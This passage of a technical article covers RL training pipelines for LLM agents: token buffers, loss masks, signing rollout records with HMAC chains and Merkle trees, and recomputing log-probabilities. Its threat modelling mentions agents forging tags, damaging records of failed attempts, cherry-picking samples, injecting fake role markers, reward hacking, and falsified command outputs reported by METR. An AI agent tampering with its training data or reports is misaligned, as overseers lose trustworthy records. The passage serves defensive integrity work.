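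Some systems still make this substitution afterwards. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *T1*, trained an agent to use a computer terminal and found no drift among the tokens that carry loss in 1,402 samples, meaning the model had sampled every token with a mask of 1. But when re-encoding changes a turn's tokens without changing its text, their software restores the original tokens before training. The model did sample the next turn's tokens, but their context in training differs slightly from the one it sampled them from. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Polar*, use a similar method to join turns from unmodified coding harnesses. The resulting error is probably small, because re-encoding changes few tokens.

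A continuous buffer also reduces computation. The trainer can process the whole trajectory in one pass, whereas a broken prefix forces it to start a new training sample and process the earlier turns again as context. Prime Intellect estimates that for five turns of equal length, a break at every boundary triples the work, because the samples contain one, two, three, four and five turns, or 15 in total instead of 5. For $n$ turns, the factor is $(n+1)/2$. LMSYS puts a typical software engineering task at 30 to 50 turns, which would mean about 15 to 25 times the work.

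The savings depend on how many turns the software can join. Xu and colleagues compared training on each model call separately with training on joined turns. Over three training steps, joining reduced the number of samples from 1,185 to 218 and the time from 189.5 to 35.2 minutes, making training 5.4 times as fast.

### Hand-written renderers or generic code

Developers disagree about how much code this requires for each model family. Prime Intellect uses renderers, which are hand-written programs that convert messages into token IDs and back for one model family. It first tried generic code that compared two versions of a dummy conversation, much as Hugging Face does, but chat templates can depend on the whole conversation. Templates like Qwen3.5's sometimes raised an error because the dummy contained no user message, and other templates silently produced the wrong tokens. The generic code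 also could not determine which token to add when a turn ended early. In these cases the system fell back to re-rendering messages, which reintroduced drift. A renderer has the rules for its model family built in. If it cannot show that an extension is safe, it returns nothing, and the calling program must handle the failure.

Hugging Face objects that renderers need new code for every new model family, and that developers must update this code whenever the template changes. It also argues that renderers mostly guard against re-encoding errors, which a buffer of sampled tokens already avoids. It accepts that renderers offer one interface for many models, fail visibly, and are easier to test than templates. Hugging Face considers a renderer the right choice, and perhaps the only one, when the model's provider accepts only messages.

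Prime Intellect and Hugging Face disagree partly because their generic methods differ. Prime Intellect's dummy conversation contained only an assistant turn, while Hugging Face's starts with a user message, and Qwen3.5 passes Hugging Face's test. Hugging Face's method also handles only tool results, whereas Prime Intellect needed to add user messages and continue after unfinished turns. If a harness adds only tool results and the template passes the test, the generic method is probably enough. Other harnesses will probably need some code for each model family.

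Generic code can miss a detail even in the simple case. Qwen's template puts a line break after the token that ends a turn, but the model stops at that token. Hugging Face's published example leaves the line break out of the buffer. The rollout engine and the trainer still see the same tokens, so the gradient is correct, but the model trains on a format slightly different from the template's. Miles adds the missing line break. LMSYS describes its approach as generic code with small corrections for particular models, a compromise between the two positions.

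### Unfinished turns, replaced tokens and rewritten histories

A turn can reach a length limit before the model produces the token that ends it. If the limit applies to the whole trajectory, the buffer ends there and the sampled tokens remain valid. If the limit applies only to that turn, the harness may continue, and the next prompt needs the missing token. Prime Intellect's renderers and Polar both add it with a mask of 0. A mask of 1 would train the model to stop wherever the limit interrupted it.

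Sometimes the software has to replace a token that the model sampled. GLM-4.7 ends its turn by producing the marker that opens the next message, so it has to predict that message's role. If it produces the user marker but the harness returns a tool result, Miles substitutes the correct marker and sets its mask to 0, which excludes the token from the loss. If the system records the replacement, later checks can distinguish it from a corrupted ID.

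Histories that the harness has compacted or otherwise rewritten are harder to handle. Hugging Face recommends treating everything up to the last rewrite as a prompt with a mask of 0 and training only on what follows. This is simple, but it may leave only a few hundred trainable tokens out of tens of thousands. Fireworks AI uses separate segments, so the model's tokens on both sides of a break remain trainable.

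Every sampled token has a well-defined probability given the prompt the model read at the time, even if the history is later rewritten. Hugging Face argues that a rewrite leaves the PPO ratio undefined, because the model never generated the new history. This is a good reason not to join the text from before and after the rewrite into one sequence, but training on them as separate segments avoids the problem. He and colleagues describe agent training this way, as a series of separate prompts and responses.

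Splitting a trajectory raises the question of how to share out its reward. In He and colleagues' coding experiments, only 36% of trajectories remained a single sample, and the average trajectory produced 2.4 samples. Suppose GRPO compares a successful attempt, with a reward of 1, to a failed one, with a reward of 0. The average reward is 0.5, but if the successful attempt is split into three segments and the failed one stays whole, averaging over segments gives 0.75. He and colleagues recommend averaging over trajectories, so that splits caused by tokenization do not change the advantages. When Xu and colleagues made every model call a separate sample and gave each one the reward of the whole trajectory, they observed significant reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without doing the task properly. NVIDIA's *On-Policy Corrections*, part of the documentation for its NeMo Gym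 library, still describes training on rewritten histories as an open research question.

### Using re-rendering as a check

Although re-rendering a conversation cannot reliably recover the sampled tokens, it can reveal errors in the buffer. Miles renders the complete message list from scratch after each rollout and compares the result with the buffer. It does not require identical token IDs, because that would flag harmless differences such as "Hel" and "lo" against "Hello". As LMSYS explains, the comparison has two parts:

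1. The program splits both sequences at the special tokens that mark message boundaries. The two lists of special tokens must match exactly.
2. It decodes the tokens between those boundaries and compares the text. Text from users, tools and the system must match exactly. The program logs differences in assistant text but does not treat them as critical, because models often produce unusual spacing or leave a reasoning block open.

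Applied to the calculator example, the comparator would give these results:

| Buffer | Re-rendered conversation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "calc" and "(" as two tokens | "calc(" as one token | Passes, because the text is the same |
| Tool call without spaces | Tool call with an added space | Logged as a difference in assistant text |
| Tool result of 319 | Tool result of 391 | Fails, because tool text differs |
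| No marker at the end of the first turn | Marker present | Fails, because the special tokens differ |
| Tool call with 17×28 | Tool call with 17×23 | Logged as a difference in assistant text |

The last row shows the comparator's main limitation. A changed model token produces the same kind of warning as an extra space. The comparator therefore helps find bugs in templates and in the code that builds the buffer, but it cannot establish that the model's own tokens are genuine. Establishing that requires signing the buffer or testing whether the model sampled its contents, which later sections discuss.

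Developers can also run this comparison before training begins. Miles has a quick test that only renders conversations and a slower one that uses a real model on a GPU. RadixArk explains that a template can pass the quick test and still fail once a parser handles real output. verl makes a similar comparison at the end of every rollout and warns the user about any difference.

### Masks from templates and role markers

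Some chat templates contain generation markers around the assistant's text, and Hugging Face's tokenizers can use them to produce a mask. Very few templates had these markers when verl's developers considered this method, so they chose another. Hugging Face's *Chat template utilities* describes a function that supplies modified templates with the markers. According to Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, its supervised fine-tuning software needs the markers to train only on assistant messages and adds them automatically for well-known model families.

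This kind of mask suits supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from a fixed set of conversations. In reinforcement learning, an assistant message can contain tokens that the model did not sample. A developer may include an example answer in the prompt, and the template may begin each assistant turn with an empty reasoning block. NVIDIA's *formatting utils*, from its AutoModel library, has a separate function that finds template-supplied tokens in an assistant turn. Yang and colleagues use a stricter rule for reinforcement learning, setting the mask to 1 if and only if the rollout engine sampled the token.

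Prime Intellect's renderers label every token with the number of the message it came from, or −1 if it belongs to the surrounding template. The trainer can use these labels to build a mask without searching the text, but it still has to distinguish assistant messages that the model produced from those that were already in the prompt.

Searching the text for role markers is less safe. An agent might open a file that contains an old conversation, including the marker that starts an assistant turn. A program searching for that marker could then mistake the rest of the file for the model's own words and set the mask to 1. Someone who controls a web page could also insert a false marker to get text of their choice into the loss.

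Parsing by token ID avoids this confusion. A real role marker is a special token with its own ID, while the same characters in ordinary text become several ordinary tokens. Prime Intellect's parser finds the special IDs and decodes only the text between them. This works only if the tokenizer treats tool output as plain text. If the tokenizer receives the whole conversation as one string, it may convert marker text in the tool output into a real special token. Labeling tokens as they enter the buffer keeps the mask correct even then, but the model could still treat tool output as a new turn.

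### Mask invariants

A program can check these properties on every record before training. Discarding the records that fail could leave too few long trajectories with many tool calls in the training data, because these have more opportunities to fail. Yang and colleagues stop the rollout with an error when a required field is missing, because dropping the sample would favor trajectories that the system recorded successfully.

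| Invariant | In the calculator example | Example of an error it catches |
|---|---|---|
| The lists of token IDs, provenance labels, mask values and log-probabilities have equal lengths | 14 entries each, including 8 unused log-probability slots | A truncated list |
| The mask is 1 exactly where the provenance is "model", apart from recorded replacements | Positions 6–9 and 13–14 | Tool output in the loss |
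| The tokens labeled "model" match the IDs that the rollout engine returned, in the same order | 4 IDs from the first turn and 2 from the second | Re-encoded text |
| Every token with a mask of 1 has a finite log-probability no greater than 0 | 6 values between −0.693 and −0.010 | A missing value or a wrong sign |
| The prompt for each turn matches the buffer up to that point, ID for ID | Positions 1–5 for the first turn and 1–12 for the second | Removed reasoning, or tokens substituted after sampling |
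| Each run of 1s matches a model turn, apart from recorded replacements | Two runs, at 6–9 and 13–14 | A missing turn boundary |
| The mask still selects the same tokens after the trainer offsets predictions by one place | For positions 2–14: 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 | A mask that is one position off |
| If the trajectory has several segments, each trainable token has a mask of 1 in only one of them | 4 tokens in the first segment and 2 in the second, for a total of 6 | A turn that counts twice |

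## Hashing and signing records between sampling and the gradient step

A record can pass all of these checks and still be false. Suppose someone changes the calculator call from "17×23" to "17×28" after the rollout ends. The lists still have equal lengths, the mask still fits the provenance labels, and every log-probability is still plausible. Comparing the tokens with the rollout engine's output would reveal the change, but only if the system had kept a second copy that nobody could alter. The system can use less storage by computing a short code from the record immediately after sampling and having the trainer recompute it before using the record. If the record has changed in between, the two codes will differ.

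### Hashes, authentication codes and signatures

A cryptographic hash function turns any sequence of bytes into a short, fixed-length value. A common one, SHA-256, produces 32 bytes. Changing one bit of the input gives an unrelated value, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash. A hash can therefore be used to detect damage in storage or transfer. Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) used SHA-256 this way in *INTELLECT-2*, when they trained a 32-billion-parameter model with help from contributors' computers around the world. Each computer hashed the model weights it had downloaded and compared the result with the hash from the training nodes. If the two differed, it discarded the weights and tried the next version.

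A plain hash stored beside the record does not protect against someone who can rewrite both. If an agent with access to the storage changed the log-probability at position 9 from −0.051 to −0.51 and replaced the old SHA-256 value with one computed from the altered record, the trainer's hash check would still pass.

A message authentication code (MAC) closes this gap with a secret key. The sender computes a short tag from the key and the record, and the receiver repeats the computation. The most common construction, HMAC, comes from Krawczyk, Bellare and Canetti (1997), in *HMAC*. For a key $K$ and a message $M$, the tag is

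$$\text{HMAC}(K, M) = H\big((K_0 \oplus \text{opad}) \parallel H((K_0 \oplus \text{ipad}) \parallel M)\big).$$

Here $H$ is the hash function, $K_0$ is the key padded with zeros to the function's block size (64 bytes for SHA-256), ipad and opad are two fixed byte patterns, and $\oplus$ combines two values bit by bit. The formula hashes twice because a single hash of the key followed by the record would be unsafe with SHA-256. Someone who had one valid tag could add bytes to the end of the record and compute a valid tag for the longer version without knowing the key. Krawczyk and his coauthors recommend using a random key at least as long as the hash (32 bytes here) and replacing it regularly.

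NIST, the US standards agency, has proposed withdrawing its older HMAC standard because it is moving the specification to a new publication and adding details for newer hash functions, not because of a weakness. According to the draft of that publication, *Keyed-Hash Message Authentication Code (HMAC)* (Sönmez Turan and Brandão, 2024), a tag shows that someone who knew the key produced it for exactly this message. A third party cannot tell which key holder that was.

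A digital signature shows who produced a record. The signer uses a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If a team rents sampling capacity, only the provider could have made a false record that carries its signature, whereas with a shared MAC key either side could have made it. Within one organization a MAC is usually enough, since the team already trusts the trainer.

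### Chains and trees

A separate tag on every turn would detect changes within a turn, but someone could still remove a whole turn along with its tag. A hash chain prevents this by including the previous tag in the next one:

$$T_k = \text{HMAC}(K,\ T_{k-1} \parallel M_k).$$

$M_k$ contains the data for turn $k$, and $T_0$ is 32 zero bytes. In the calculator example, $T_1$ covers positions 1 to 9, and $T_2$ covers positions 10 to 14 together with $T_1$. Changing the calculator call invalidates both tags. If the final turn is missing, the shorter chain is still valid, so the last turn needs an end-of-episode marker.

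A Merkle tree does the same job for a whole batch. It combines hashes in pairs until one value, the root, remains. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, define such a tree for public logs of website certificates. For a group of four attempts with data $d_1$ to $d_4$, the root is

$$h_i = H(0 \parallel d_i), \qquad \text{root} = H\big(1 \parallel H(1 \parallel h_1 \parallel h_2) \parallel H(1 \parallel h_3 \parallel h_4)\big).$$

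The leading byte, 0 or 1, prevents anyone from passing off a pair of hashes as a record. To prove that the first attempt belongs to the batch, the system supplies $h_2$ and the combined hash of the third and fourth attempts. The verifier computes $h_1$ from the first attempt's record, combines the three hashes and compares the result with the signed root.

A trainer that receives the whole batch does not need these proofs, because it can rebuild the root from all the records. They help when a training process receives only a few records, or when an auditor later wants to check a single one. Systems that sample continuously can add records to one growing tree instead of building a tree for each batch. Laurie and his coauthors describe a proof that a newer tree contains all the records of an older one in the same order. For $n$ records, the proof uses at most $\lceil \log_2 n \rceil + 1$ hashes,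 or 21 for a million records.

The operator of a hash tree can show different roots to different people, so the trainer and any auditor should compare the roots they received. Steele, Birkholz and colleagues (2026), in *CBOR Object Signing and Encryption (COSE) Receipts*, provide a standard format for signed proofs. They recommend leaving the root out of the proof so that the verifier has to compute it and cannot mistakenly check a signature on a root that does not match the record.

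| Method | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Hash stored beside the record | Accidental damage | Changes by anyone who can rewrite both |
| MAC | Changes by anyone without the key | Changes by any key holder |
| Digital signature | Changes by anyone without the private key | False records from the signer |
| Chain of tags | Removed, inserted or reordered turns | A missing final turn, unless the chain has an end marker |
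| Merkle tree with a signed root | Changed, added or missing records in a batch | Different roots shown to different people |

### Where to keep the key

A MAC is useful only if the agent cannot read the key. If the program that records tokens runs inside the agent's container, as in Fireworks AI's reference setup, the key must be kept outside the container. An agent that gained root access could otherwise copy the key and produce valid tags for altered records. Encrypting the key inside the container would not help, because the recorder would have to decrypt it there.

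The rollout engine is the safest place for the key, because it can tag the tokens before they leave the process that sampled them. It records which tokens it received as input and which it sampled, which is enough to build the loss mask, but it has no record of whether a prompt token came from a user, a tool or the template. A gateway between the harness and the rollout engine can add that information, but it cannot detect errors introduced before the data reached it.

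The session server that holds the token buffer in Miles would be a suitable gateway. According to LMSYS, it also stores the log-probabilities and can send both directly to training. The agent's container then never has to return token data, so it has nothing to tag.

### Writing the record as bytes

Hashes and tags apply to bytes, so the signer and the trainer have to use exactly the same ones. The tag should cover every field that affects the gradient or the interpretation of another field:

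| Field | Reason to include it |
|---|---|
| Token IDs | The trainer cannot rebuild them |
| Origin labels | The loss mask depends on them |
| Log-probabilities, as raw bytes | They enter the loss under bypass and mismatch correction |
| Sampling settings, such as temperature | They determine the distribution that the log-probabilities describe |
| Weight version | It sets the record's age and the weights for any comparison |
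| Run, prompt group, episode and turn numbers | They show where the data belong |
| Stop reason | It distinguishes a finished answer from one that reached a length limit |

Joining the fields without marking their lengths would be ambiguous. Episode 1, turn 12 and episode 11, turn 2 would both become "112". Fixed-width fields or explicit lengths prevent this.

Log-probabilities need particular care because printing or rounding them can change the hash. The rollout engine stores the value at position 6, the logarithm of 0.5, as a 32-bit float with the bytes BF 31 72 18. One program might print this as −0.6931472, while another converts it to 64 bits first and prints −0.6931471824645996. The two strings have different hashes even though they come from the same four bytes. Rounding to −0.693 and converting back to 32 bits gives BF 31 68 73, which would also fail verification.

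Standardizing the JSON formatting does not solve this problem. *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)*, by Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, gives rules for writing the same data the same way every time. The rules sort the field names, remove spaces and use one spelling for each number, so that 1E30 becomes 1e+30. They treat every number as a 64-bit value, and the two printed log-probabilities would remain different because their 64-bit values differ. The scheme also writes negative zero as 0 and stops with an error at NaN ("not a number"), which some software may use to mark tokens without a log-probability.

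CBOR, a binary format structured like JSON, avoids decimal text. The deterministic rules in its internet standard, IETF's *RFC 8949* (2020), require sorted field names and the shortest exact form of every number, so a log-probability of −0.5 would take 16 bits and the one at position 6 would take 32. Developers would still have to decide how to treat negative zero, different forms of NaN and very small numbers that some hardware rounds to zero. They can avoid these decisions by storing the whole list of log-probabilities as one string of raw bytes, four per value in a fixed order.

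The same idea works for the complete record. Lundblade (2026) points out in the draft standard *CBOR Serialization and Determinism* that most signed data do not need deterministic encoding, because the recipient gets the exact bytes that the sender signed. It matters only if the recipient has to rebuild those bytes. Lundblade calls wrapping the signed data in a byte string "the most reliable approach". For rollout records, this means storing the tagged bytes as a single block and parsing them only after verifying the tag. If the system also stores tokens and log-probabilities in separate columns for convenience, the trainer should ignore those columns.

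### The procedure, step by step

1. Before sampling, the gateway assigns each episode a number that it never reuses within the run.
2. After each turn, the signer (the rollout engine or gateway) writes the new tokens and the other fields in the fixed format, computes $T_k$ and stores it with the bytes. The last turn also contains an end marker and the total number of turns.
3. The grader tags the reward together with the episode's final $T_k$, using its own key. Without the link to $T_k$, someone could exchange the rewards of a successful and a failed attempt.
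4. The signer builds a Merkle tree from the final tags and tagged rewards. It signs the root, the number of records and the range of episode numbers.
5. Just before computing the loss, the trainer checks the signature, recomputes every tag and the root, and checks the numbers and weight versions.
6. The trainer builds its tensors from the bytes it has just verified.

Reading the file again after step 5 would give someone time to change it. The same problem arises if a separate program verifies the records when they enter the buffer and the trainer loads them an hour later.

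The numbers detect interference that leaves every individual record intact:

| Interference | What the trainer finds |
|---|---|
| Someone removes episode 137 | A gap in the numbers, and 511 records instead of 512 |
| Someone copies a successful episode | The same number twice |
| Someone exchanges two turns | Turn numbers out of order and a broken chain |
| Someone removes the last turn | No end marker |
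| Someone reuses a record from an earlier batch | An episode number that the trainer has already used |

A crashed rollout also leaves a gap in the numbering, so the signer should issue a short tagged record marking the episode as failed. Otherwise the trainer could not distinguish a crash from a deletion. The numbers also help detect an agent that calls the gateway directly, samples several answers and submits only the best, because the gateway would have numbered and tagged every answer and the unused ones would be missing from the record.

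Jaghouar and colleagues faced a related problem, since contributors could choose easy questions. Each contributor's computer had to select its questions with a random seed calculated from its address, the training step and the number of submissions it had already made in that step. Validators repeated the calculation to check that the contributor had answered those questions.

Quietly dropping a record whose tag fails can make things worse, because an agent that could damage files but not forge tags might damage the records of its failed attempts. The trainer would then discard those records and train only on the successes. Stopping the run is the safest response. If that is too disruptive, the trainer can drop the whole prompt group and count the tag failures. Grail, a network in which independent operators generate rollouts, has a similar rule. According to its *Miner Setup*, an operator's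 software drops the entire group of 16 rollouts if it cannot produce a proof for one of them, because validators check the group's size.

### Changes that the trainer has to make

Training software routinely alters records for good reasons, and each change would invalidate a tag on the finished training sample. The solution is to tag the original record, leave it unchanged and have the trainer make all later changes itself:

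| Change | What the trainer does after verification |
|---|---|
| Padding records to equal length | Adds padding tokens with a mask of 0 |
| Packing several records into one sequence | Joins verified records and keeps their boundaries |
| Filtering out some records | Applies the filter and logs the omitted episode numbers |
| Replacing a boundary token | Makes the replacement listed in the next turn and sets its mask to 0 |
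| Adding a line break that the template requires | Reads it as a template token at the start of the next turn |

The boundary token that Miles replaces for GLM-4.7 is the hardest case, because the change happens during sampling. The first turn's tag should cover the token the model sampled, since the recorded log-probability is for that token. The second turn's data should list the position, the old token and the new one. The trainer can then reproduce the model's second-turn context and exclude the replacement from the loss.

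Filtering should happen in the trainer as well, because a separate filtering program could remove records selectively. If the filter has to run elsewhere, it can send the trainer the remaining records with their Merkle proofs and a list of the episodes it removed. The trainer could then check that the remaining and removed episodes together make up the whole batch, but not that the filter followed its own rules.

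### Cost

Hashing and signing the records takes very little compute. Each token needs 4 bytes for its ID, 4 for its log-probability and 1 for its origin label. The other fields add little. The calculation below assumes that one processor core hashes 1 GB per second.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Size of a long record | 50,000 tokens × 9 bytes | 450 KB |
| Time to hash it | 450 KB ÷ 1 GB/s | 0.45 milliseconds |
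| Time to hash 512 such records | 512 × 0.45 milliseconds | 0.23 seconds |
| Tags for 50 turns | 50 × 32 bytes | 1.6 KB |
| Merkle proof for one of 512 records | $\log_2 512 = 9$ hashes × 32 bytes | 288 bytes |

Even at a tenth of this speed, hashing a record would take less than 5 milliseconds. HMAC adds only a few 64-byte blocks per turn, and Krawczyk and colleagues note that software can compute two of them in advance. The chain keeps the work proportional to the record's length. If the signer rehashed the entire buffer after each of 50 equally long turns, it would process 25.5 times as much data.

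The larger burden is engineering time. Someone has to manage the keys, keep the byte format stable across software versions and investigate failed tag checks, most of which will probably come from bugs. A team that runs trusted tools on its own machines may reasonably start with plain hashes, but it should switch to keyed tags once agents run arbitrary code near the recorder or records pass through storage that others can write to.

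### Current training systems

For each rollout in Grail, an operator uploads a commitment that contains the tokens and a signature, plus a second signature over a challenge derived from a seed, a block of the network's blockchain and a one-time number. The challenge should make it harder to reuse an old submission. In Grail's recommended multi-GPU setup, the processes that compute the proofs have no access to the operator's signing key, so the parent process signs the hashes they return. Grail's guide lists the log-probabilities separately from the commitment and does not specify whether a signature covers them.

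In Grail, the operator owns the signing key, so a signature identifies who submitted a rollout but does not prevent that operator from submitting a false one. Validators therefore check the operators' proofs and log-probabilities.

INTELLECT-2 used SHA-256 to check the weights sent to contributors, and contributors signed transactions on a shared ledger, but Jaghouar and colleagues do not describe a signature on the rollout files. Validators instead compared fingerprints of the model's internal activations with their own calculations. Creating the fingerprints reduced sampling speed by about 1%. Validators also checked each file's format and rejected rewards and advantages outside fixed limits. A limit on rewards would catch a value of 1,000 but not a 0 changed to a 1.

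LMSYS doesn't describe any hashes or tags in Miles. Tagging the buffer in the session server would be a small addition and would expose later changes to model tokens. The comparator in Miles only logs these changes.

### Errors that a valid tag cannot reveal

A valid tag shows that the record has not changed since the signer tagged it, but not that the record was correct at that point. If a bug shifts every log-probability by one position before tagging, the wrong values will still pass the trainer's check. The same happens if the rollout engine reports probabilities from before it applied the temperature setting, or if a provider samples from a cheaper model and signs the result as the agreed model's output.

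Tool output has a similar weakness, because the gateway tags whatever the harness sends. The gateway would have given valid tags even to the falsified command outputs that METR found in OpenAI's evaluation. Detecting this kind of deception would require the tool to run outside the agent's control and tag its own output together with the command it executed.

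## Recomputing old-policy probabilities in the trainer: steps and cost

To catch log-probabilities that were already wrong before tagging, the trainer can compute them itself with one forward pass over the finished trajectory. The procedure has five steps:

1. Load the weights that sampled the tokens.
2. Feed in the recorded token IDs with the positions and context they had during sampling.
3. Apply the rollout engine's temperature and any limit on which tokens it could sample.
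4. Run the forward pass without gradients and keep the log-probability of each sampled token.
5. Store the results before the first gradient step.

A mistake in any step can still produce plausible numbers, so developers have to look for it in averages over many tokens. Two of the metrics that Li describes for verl are useful here: the mean of the weight $w_t = \pi_{\text{old}}/\mu$, and the average log difference, which is the recorded log-probability minus the recomputed one. If the recorded values are the true sampling probabilities, both averages have known limits:

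$$\mathbb{E}_\mu\left[\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}}{\mu}\right] = \sum_{a:\,\mu(a)>0} \pi_{\text{old}}(a) \le 1, \qquad \mathbb{E}_\mu\left[\log \mu - \log \pi_{\text{old}}\right] \ge 0.$$

The mean weight is 1 unless the trainer gives some probability to tokens that the rollout engine could not sample, in which case it is below 1. The average log difference is the KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are, which is never negative. A single batch can break these limits by chance, but if the averages break them batch after batch, the recorded values are probably not the ones the rollout engine sampled from. Loading the wrong model weights in the trainer cannot cause this, because the limits hold for any $\pi_{\text{old}}$.

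### Loading the right weights

If the rollout engine waits for each update before it samples again, the trainer starts each batch with the same weights that sampled it. But the two programs hold separate copies of the weights, and a transfer between them can fail partway. NVIDIA's *Add New Models*, a guide to adding models to its training software, describes two symptoms of faulty transfers. If some of the rollout engine's weights aren't updated after each training step, the gap between its log-probabilities and the trainer's can grow as training continues. If the transfer reorders or reshapes weights incorrectly, the generated text tends to be very wrong.

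The version number in the record does not rule this out. According to vLLM's *Weight Transfer*, one command changes the version number without changing any weights. If a transfer fails, the model stays partly reloaded, but the server's health check still passes. A controller that relied on the health check could then resume sampling from a mixture of old and new weights, probably under the old version number. vLLM offers a test program that sends a checkpoint to a running server and compares the server's outputs before and after.

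The fault can also be in the trainer. In *Degraded RL training with v0.10.2*, a thread on vLLM's forum, Prime Intellect's developers reported that rewards got worse after they upgraded vLLM. They suspected its new way of computing log-probabilities, but exporting the values at a different point made no difference. The cause was their trainer's checkpoint-loading code. Comparing log-probabilities from vLLM and the trainer before the first update, when both should have the same weights, would probably have pointed to this sooner.

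### Keeping positions and context

The token buffer described earlier supplies the right IDs, but the trainer can still give them the wrong context. Trainers often pack several trajectories into one long sequence to avoid wasting computation on padding. Jaghouar and colleagues packed trajectories into sequences of up to 32,000 tokens and adapted the attention mask, which controls which tokens each position can read. Without that change, a trainer that packed the calculator example after another trajectory would score "calc" as a continuation of an unrelated conversation.

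This mistake raises the average log difference but leaves the mean weight near 1. Only the first trajectory in each pack matches its record, so scoring a later trajectory both alone and in its pack reveals the problem.

### Applying the temperature and token limits

The rollout engine does not always sample from the model's raw distribution. It can divide the logits $z$ by a temperature $T$:

$$\pi_T(a) = \frac{\exp(z_a/T)}{\sum_b \exp(z_b/T)}.$$

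A temperature below 1 makes likely tokens more likely. Top-k sampling keeps only the $k$ most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose total probability reaches $p$. Both then rescale the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1.

Suppose three tokens have raw probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. At a temperature of 0.5 these become 0.658, 0.237 and 0.105. With top-k sampling and $k=2$ instead, they become 0.625, 0.375 and 0. If only one of the two programs accounts for the setting, the averages are:

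| Setting | Error | Average log difference | Mean weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.5 | The trainer ignores the temperature | +0.057 | 1.00 |
| Temperature 0.5 | The record contains raw probabilities | −0.057 | 1.11 |
| Top-k, $k=2$ | The trainer ignores the limit | +0.223 | 0.80 |
| Top-k, $k=2$ | The record contains raw probabilities | −0.223 | 1.25 |

The sign of the log difference shows which program is wrong. If the mean weight is 0.80, the trainer gives 20% of its probability to tokens that the rollout engine excluded.

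Li's example code warns the user if the mean weight is below 0.5 or above 2, or if the average log difference exceeds 0.1 in either direction. Neither temperature error in the table would trigger the warning. These limits are suitable for detecting severe distribution shift, but someone looking for bugs should also investigate small, persistent deviations.

With top-p sampling, if the trainer recomputes the set of permitted tokens, a tiny numerical difference can exclude a token that the rollout engine sampled. That token's recomputed probability is then 0 and its log-probability is minus infinity. vLLM can return the permitted set for each generated token, so the trainer can apply the recorded set instead. The trainer must apply the same set and temperature to the current policy, or the PPO ratio will not start at 1.

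### Running the pass and storing the result

Turning gradients off saves memory because the trainer does not have to keep intermediate results for a backward pass. The trainer also needs only one output value per token, the log-probability of the sampled token. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, the full logits for one 20,000-token trajectory would take 12 GB at 4 bytes per value, while the log-probabilities of the sampled tokens take 80 KB.

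Leaving gradients on can also stop the model from learning. The gradient of the PPO ratio would become

$$\nabla_\theta r_t = r_t\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_{\text{old}}\big),$$

and at the first step the two terms cancel. The ratio would look normal at 1, but the gradient would be 0 apart from any other terms in the loss.

When a batch supports several updates, the trainer should recompute the old-policy probabilities for the whole batch before the first update. Jaghouar and colleagues, for example, generated 4,096 samples per rollout step and divided them into eight groups of 512, with one update per group. If the trainer scores all eight groups at the start, the ratios in the last group reflect the seven updates before it. If it scored each group just before using it, every ratio would be 1 and the fraction of clipped tokens would stay at 0 throughout training.

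### ServiceNow's move to a new vLLM engine

Several of these errors occurred together when the software company ServiceNow moved its training system from vLLM's V0 engine to the rewritten V1 engine. The system, introduced in *PipelineRL* (Piché, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2025), calculates PPO ratios from vLLM's recorded log-probabilities. After the move, the clip rate, entropy and reward diverged from those of the earlier run. *vLLM V0 to V1* (Pardinas and Kamalloo, 2026) explains the causes.

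By default, V1 returned raw log-probabilities from before temperature scaling and token limits, but PipelineRL required the adjusted ones. Changing one setting removed the offset in the average, and the mean policy ratio stayed very close to 1. The clip rate and KL divergence still differed from the V0 run. This can happen because, by the identity above, the mean weight is about 1 once the record contains the true sampling probabilities, however far apart the two policies are.

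Three further changes brought the new engine into line:

- The team turned off prefix caching and asynchronous scheduling. A prefix cache stores the model's internal results for text it has already read. If the cache survives a weight update, new weights can continue from results that old weights produced.
- It changed the way new weights arrive during sampling. The first V1 run also lagged further behind the trainer later in training than the corrected run did.
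- It computed the model's final layer in 32-bit precision, as the trainer did. The next section discusses numerical causes of this kind.

With all four fixes, the reward followed the V0 run again. Pardinas and Kamalloo do not report testing these three changes separately, so each one's contribution is unclear. They also aimed to match V0, not to sample exactly from one set of weights. V0 kept cached results when new weights arrived, and they configured V1 to do the same.

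Under recompute-only, the raw log-probabilities would not have affected the loss, but the lag and cached results would still have affected which tokens the model sampled. Pardinas and Kamalloo advise against starting with mismatch correction because it could compensate for a broken rollout engine and make training curves harder to interpret. For later improvements, they recommend keeping the recorded values and also recomputing the old policy in the trainer, which would let developers measure the two sources of change separately.

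### When no extra pass is necessary

If the trainer takes only one gradient step per batch, the old policy and the current policy are the same, so the forward pass that computes the loss already produces the old policy's log-probabilities. The trainer can copy them, block gradients through the copy and use it for the denominator of the probability ratio. verl's developers added this shortcut for on-policy training in August 2025.

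The trainer can also compare these values with the recorded ones, so checking the record requires no extra pass either. Splitting the batch into smaller pieces to save memory does not change this, as long as the weights stay the same until all the pieces have contributed to the gradient.

With several updates per batch, only the first group can use the shortcut. In Jaghouar and colleagues' setup, the shortcut would save at most one-eighth of the recomputation.

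### Old weights and mixed versions

In asynchronous training, the rollout engine keeps sampling while the trainer updates the model. The resulting lag is often several training steps, and *Predicting and Controlling Staleness in Fully Asynchronous RL Training* (Dong, Goel and Yu, 2026) calls it staleness. By the time a record arrives, the trainer may no longer have the weights that produced it.

Jaghouar and colleagues computed the old policy's log-probabilities in the trainer, using the trainer's own weights at the start of the optimization step. The rollouts themselves came from weights at least two rollout steps, or 16 updates, old. They said they recomputed the log-probabilities because vLLM's were not numerically stable enough. The trainer could also ignore where the rollout weights had come from. In preliminary tests with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, rewards matched those of synchronous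 training even with a lag of four steps.

verl's *Recipe* for fully asynchronous training makes the opposite choice and uses recorded log-probabilities by default. It argues that a log-probability belongs to a particular token and a particular version of the weights, so the denominator of the ratio has to come from the rollout. However, it also mentions that metrics and answer lengths can become unstable late in training. An experimental setting therefore computes log-probabilities in the trainer as well, so that users can apply mismatch correction.

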